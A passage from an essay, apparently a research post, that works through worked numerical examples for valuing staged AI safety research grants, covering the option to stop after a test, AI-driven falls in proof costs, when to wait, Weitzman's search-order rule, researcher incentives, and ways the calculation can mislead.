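Roberts and Weitzman also assumed that a project produces nothing useful until it is finished, but AI safety agendas often do. Suppose the first stage will yield software and training worth £3m to other people, and the funder's counterfactual share is 30%. This adds £0.9m whatever happens later, so the grant with the imperfect test is worth £6.7m. With an uninformative test, the by-products almost pay for the first stage, and the loss falls to £0.1m.

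A funder can easily count the same benefit twice here. If the software is useful mainly because it makes the second stage possible, the £150m already includes its value. The option value already includes the money saved by stopping, because the £5.8m includes the cost of only 26 second stages.

Deadlines can matter more than by-products. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the result, even if correct, will arrive after developers have made the decisions it was meant to inform. Success is then worth £90m on average instead of £150m, and the grant is worth

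0.08 × 90 − 0.26 × 20 − 1 = 1.0

So a 40% chance of being late removes more than 80% of the grant's value, because the costs stay the same. If the chance rises above about 48%, the funder should not pay for even the first stage unless the by-products justify it.

### When AI makes the second stage cheaper

AI has greatly reduced the cost of some research, most clearly in mathematics. Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some of these changes only recorded solutions that mathematicians had found years earlier.

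A year later the pace was very different. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August 2026. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took only about $2,000 of computing in total. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

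In October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result is about $1,000 to $11,000. OpenAI also supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems.

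*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The same analyst estimated that mathematics had made about 25 years of normal progress in six months, as reported in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026).

Suppose £15m of the £20m second stage was budgeted for people to produce proofs, and AI can now produce them for almost nothing. The second stage then costs about £5m, or about £10m if only £10m was budgeted for proofs. The table uses the imperfect test and leaves out by-products and deadlines.

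| Cost of second stage | Value if the funder commits to both stages | Value if it can stop after the test | Value of the right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m | −£6m | £5.8m | £5.8m |
| £10m | £4m | £8.4m | £4.4m |
| £5m | £9m | £9.7m | £0.7m |

A cheaper second stage makes the agenda more valuable but reduces the value of the right to stop. When a mistake costs only £5m, there is less to gain from avoiding it, and the test still wrongly rejects two viable agendas in ten. If the first stage were only a test, the funder would do slightly better to skip it and go straight to the second stage, which would be worth £10m. Doval (2017) studied the general version of this choice in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, where a searcher can pay to inspect a box or take it unopened.

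There are three reasons not to apply the table's bottom row to every theoretical agenda. The first is that AI has mainly made it cheaper to answer questions that somebody has already stated precisely. An agenda whose hardest problem is defining "harm" or "mechanistic" may still need most of its £20m. Similarly, software proofs have become cheaper, but people still have to get the specifications right.

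A proof may not be useful as soon as it exists. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. Safety researchers who receive a thousand-page proof may likewise need time and money to work out what developers should do with it.

The third is that AI makes the work cheaper for everyone. If there is now an even chance that someone else would soon get the same result, the funder can claim only £75m of the £150m. With a £5m second stage, the grant is then worth £3.7m, less than it was worth before AI reduced the cost. ARIA cancelled its £18m machine-learning award for a similar reason. The same progress may also bring the deadline closer. With a £5m second stage and a 40% chance of being late, the grant is worth £4.9m.

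### Paying now or waiting

If costs are falling, a funder may do better to wait. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) explains when waiting is better by separating uncertainty that only the work can resolve from uncertainty that time will resolve anyway.

In one of his examples, a project needs $1 now, with an even chance that it will then be finished or need another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The investor should start, even though the average cost of finishing is $3, because she can quit if the project turns out to need the extra $4. With that option she gains 0.5 × 2.80 − 1, or 40 cents, on average, and she would learn nothing by waiting.

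In another example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing today gains 20 cents. An investor who waits will invest only if the cost falls, and gains 0.5 × $1.20, or 60 cents, on average. She should wait, because the cost will change whether or not she invests.

Only the first stage can show whether the research agenda is viable, but AI may make the second stage cheaper whatever the funder does. So it often makes sense to pay for the first stage now and delay the second.

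Suppose the agenda has passed its test, which raises its chance of being viable to 8 in 26, or about 31%. The expected value of success is now £46m. If the price of the second stage is sure to fall from £20m to £5m within a year, waiting saves £15m, which is worthwhile unless the delay would destroy more than about a third of the value of success. If there is only an even chance that the price will fall, waiting saves £7.5m on average, and is worthwhile unless the delay would destroy more than about a sixth of that value.

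Delaying the first stage gains the funder much less, at most the £1m it saves. Before the test, eight in every 100 agendas can be expected to succeed, and their value averages £12m across all 100. A delay that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost £1.2m per agenda. A funder should postpone the first stage only if the agenda's viability will become clear without it, or if a much better test is coming.

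Waiting can also break up a research team, and the funder may not be able to get it back once its members have found other jobs. In this respect, the team is a little like the wild land in Arrow and Fisher's problem. If the second stage is worth postponing, a small grant to keep the core of the team together may also be worthwhile. Dewey made a similar argument for continuing some of MIRI's research despite his 10% estimate.

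### Which agenda to try first

Funders usually choose among several agendas. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a simple version of this problem. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an unknown prize, and she can keep only the best prize she finds.

Weitzman gave each box an index, z. If Pandora already held a prize worth exactly z, she would not care whether she opened that box or stopped. When there is no delay, z is the number that solves

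cost of opening = average gain above z

Only prizes bigger than z count towards the gain, because Pandora would keep what she has rather than take anything smaller. She should open the box with the highest index next, and stop when she holds a prize larger than the index of every closed box.

Suppose the agenda with the £20m second stage has a rival that tackles the same problem in another way. The rival costs £5m and has a 60% chance of producing something worth £60m. On its own, it is worth 0.6 × £60m − £5m = £31m, compared with £5.8m for the original agenda, so most people would start with the rival.

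For the original agenda, the average cost of both stages is £1m + £5.2m, and there is an 8% chance of a prize worth £150m:

6.2 = 0.08 × (150 − z), so z = 72.5

For the rival:

5 = 0.6 × (60 − z), so z ≈ 51.7

The original agenda has the higher index, so the funder should try it first. If it succeeds, the funder doesn't need to try the rival and saves £5m. If the funder starts with the rival, it will want to try the original agenda afterwards even if the rival succeeds, because the original could still be worth much more than the rival's £60m. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar explanation for another case in which the better-looking box should be opened second.

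Choosing the right order is worth only £0.4m here, because it gives an 8% chance of saving £5m. The gain was also small in Weitzman's example, where starting with the riskier of two technologies raised the expected value from 55.9 to 56.3. The main lesson for a funder is that a long shot can deserve an early trial even if a safer project has a much higher average value. How badly the long shot does when it fails does not affect the order.

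Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, including that there is time to open the boxes one at a time. If the funder has time for only one of the two agendas, it should choose the rival, which is worth £31m. If the deadline is near, it might fund both at once and accept that one may be wasted. Weitzman also noted that a cheap project might deserve to go first if it produces benefits while the search continues. This is a reason to favour agendas with useful by-products.

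The rule also assumes that only the best prize counts, which is often false for AI safety. A proof that a sandbox has no exploitable bugs and an estimate of how often a model misbehaves are useful together, so success with one does not make the other worthless. In such cases, a funder with enough money should judge each agenda separately.

Some projects are worth nothing without each other. Suppose a guarantee worth £60m needs both a world model and a verifier, which cost £5m each. The world model has a 20% chance of working and the verifier 90%. Weitzman's rule would lead the funder to reject both, because neither has any value alone. Together they are worth trying, and the funder should begin with the world model. The plan is then worth £4.8m, because the funder will usually learn of a failure after spending £5m. If the funder starts with the verifier, the plan is worth only £1.3m, because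 the funder will usually pay for both parts before learning of a failure. Research teams often start with the part most likely to work, because it is also the easiest to show to a funder.

Learning about one agenda can also change a funder's view of others. Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, it would be better to start with a box whose contents help predict what is in the others, but he found no simple rule for this.

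### The cost of stopping too readily

There is good evidence that researchers do different work when their funding might be cut off, and the calculations so far don't account for this.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose people rather than projects, typically supported them for five years and usually renewed the first term. If it decided not to renew, it still funded them for two more years while they looked for other money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically gave three-year grants for specified projects and was much less forgiving at renewal.

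One study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH grants. It estimated that HHMI's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. HHMI's scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

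The timing is the most important result for a funder that wants to stop early. The two groups performed about equally for three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A strict review after a year or two would have found no benefit.

HHMI ended support for about 15% of scientists at their first review and 28% of the rest at their second. Recent achievements strongly affected the second decision but had no clear effect on the first. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

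The study has limits. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do original work. It also gave them more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Laboratory biology is also very different from AI safety theory, where a deadline may arrive before a five-year grant ends.

A funder can calculate the value of patience in the same way as the value of the right to stop. Suppose the funder doubles first-stage funding to £2m, and the extra time lets 90% of viable agendas pass and only 10% of unviable ones. The grant is then worth £7.9m, compared with £5.8m under the shorter test. If instead the funder keeps the shorter test, and its researchers respond by choosing safer problems, which lowers the chance of a viable agenda from 10% to 7%, the grant is worth about £2.6m.

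Funders should still be willing to stop a programme, but they should set the first review late enough to tell a good agenda from a bad one. They should also make clear that an honest negative result will not count against the researchers who found it.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

All the numbers in the example are invented, and a real funder would also have to guess some of theirs. The table shows how different problems, taken one at a time, would change the £5.8m.

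| What goes wrong | Value of the grant |
|---|---|
| The chance that the agenda is viable is 5%, not 10% | £0.4m |
| The test passes 40% of unviable agendas, not 20% | £2.2m |
| The test is a milestone that 90% of all agendas reach, and the funder continues whenever it is reached | −£5.5m |
| The funder continues after half of all failed tests | −£0.1m |
| Every £1 of the grant takes people away from work worth £1.50 | £2.7m |
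| One in ten of the unviable agendas that pass leads to a false guarantee that does £200m of harm | £2.2m |

The most obvious problem is that nobody can measure whether an agenda like ARC's has a 10% or a 2% chance of being viable. But the funder does not need an exact figure. In the example, the grant is worth making if the chance is above about 4.6%, so advisers do not need to agree on whether it is 8% or 15%. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the calculation cannot settle the question, but they can focus on whether the chance is above that threshold. If the funder records its estimates, it can also check later whether agendas given a 10% chance turn out to be viable about a tenth of the time, though with a few large grants a decade, this will take a long time.

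A poor milestone does more damage. A competent team can hire ten people, publish four papers and hold a workshop whether or not its main idea is sound, so a funder that treats these as evidence will pay for nearly every second stage. A useful test is a result that would be surprising if the agenda were unviable. For ARC, it might be an estimate that beats sampling on a trained network because it uses something the network has learned. By that standard, the review of logical induction behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal for MIRI was only a partial test.

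The right to stop is also worthless to a funder that never uses it. After two years, the funder may be reluctant to stop because it knows the researchers, has praised their work in public and would have to put them out of a job, and it can easily explain away a failed test. In the example, the grant becomes worthless if the funder overrides even half of the failed tests. The simplest protection is to make stopping the default, so that the second stage begins only if somebody makes a new case for it.

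Funders can also make the opposite mistake and stop too often. Researchers usually know more than their funder about how the work is going, and the funder may be unable to tell bad luck from a bad idea. Pindyck cites related work by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, in which investors pay for a project and managers decide whether to abandon it. If the two sides have conflicting interests and unequal information about the cost, too many projects end early. Outside reviewers who can follow the research in detail reduce both mistakes, but some of these agendas have very few such reviewers.

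Lists of by-products make agendas look better than they are, because people write them about agendas that left something behind. Suppose three agendas out of ten produced by-products worth £3m each and the other seven produced nothing. Someone who studies only those three will expect £3m from the next agenda, but the average across all ten is £0.9m. At a 30% counterfactual share, by-products add £0.27m to the value of a grant. The six agendas described here are probably not typical either, since a forgotten agenda would have been much harder to write about.

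The budget also leaves out the value of the work the researchers would otherwise have done. Somebody who can prove new theorems about neural networks could probably also do good work on monitoring or evaluations. If that work would have been worth more than her salary, the true cost of the grant is higher than the amount the funder pays. This matters less for a mathematician who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, and in her case the true cost may even be lower than that amount.

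False assurance is harder to price, and it could outweigh everything else. An agenda can appear to succeed when its theorem rests on a bad specification or its estimate misses a hidden common cause. If a developer then releases a system it would otherwise have held back, the grant has made the world more dangerous. In the example, 18 agendas in every 100 are unviable but pass the test. If one in ten of these ends in a false guarantee that people rely on, the grant becomes harmful on average once the damage exceeds about £320m. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could easily cost more than that. The funder can reduce the risk by requiring the project to publish its assumptions and pay outsiders to attack them.

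This method can go wrong in so many ways that small differences in calculated value are a poor basis for ranking agendas. It is more useful for finding the one or two estimates that would change the decision, and for noticing when a grant is described as an experiment but no result would end it.

### What to write down before paying

A grant-maker can do most of this on two pages, and should do it before the first payment, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to remember the plan differently.

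- What would count as success, who would use it, and how much would we pay to have it today?
- How likely is the agenda to be viable, who made that estimate, and how low would it have to be for us to refuse?
- What result should a viable agenda produce by the end of the first stage that an unviable one probably would not? How often would each kind pass?
- On what date will we decide, who will decide, and what happens to the money if nobody does?
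- Is that date late enough for a good but slow idea to show promise?
- If we stop, how long will we keep paying the staff, and will they publish what went wrong?
- When would the result be too late to matter, and how likely is it to miss that date?
- Which parts of the second stage is AI likely to make cheaper, and would somebody else then do the work without us?
- Which by-products will outsiders use even if the agenda fails, and what did similar agendas that failed leave behind?
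- What would these researchers do without the grant?
- What might people wrongly believe is safe if the agenda appears to succeed, and who will we pay to look for the mistake?
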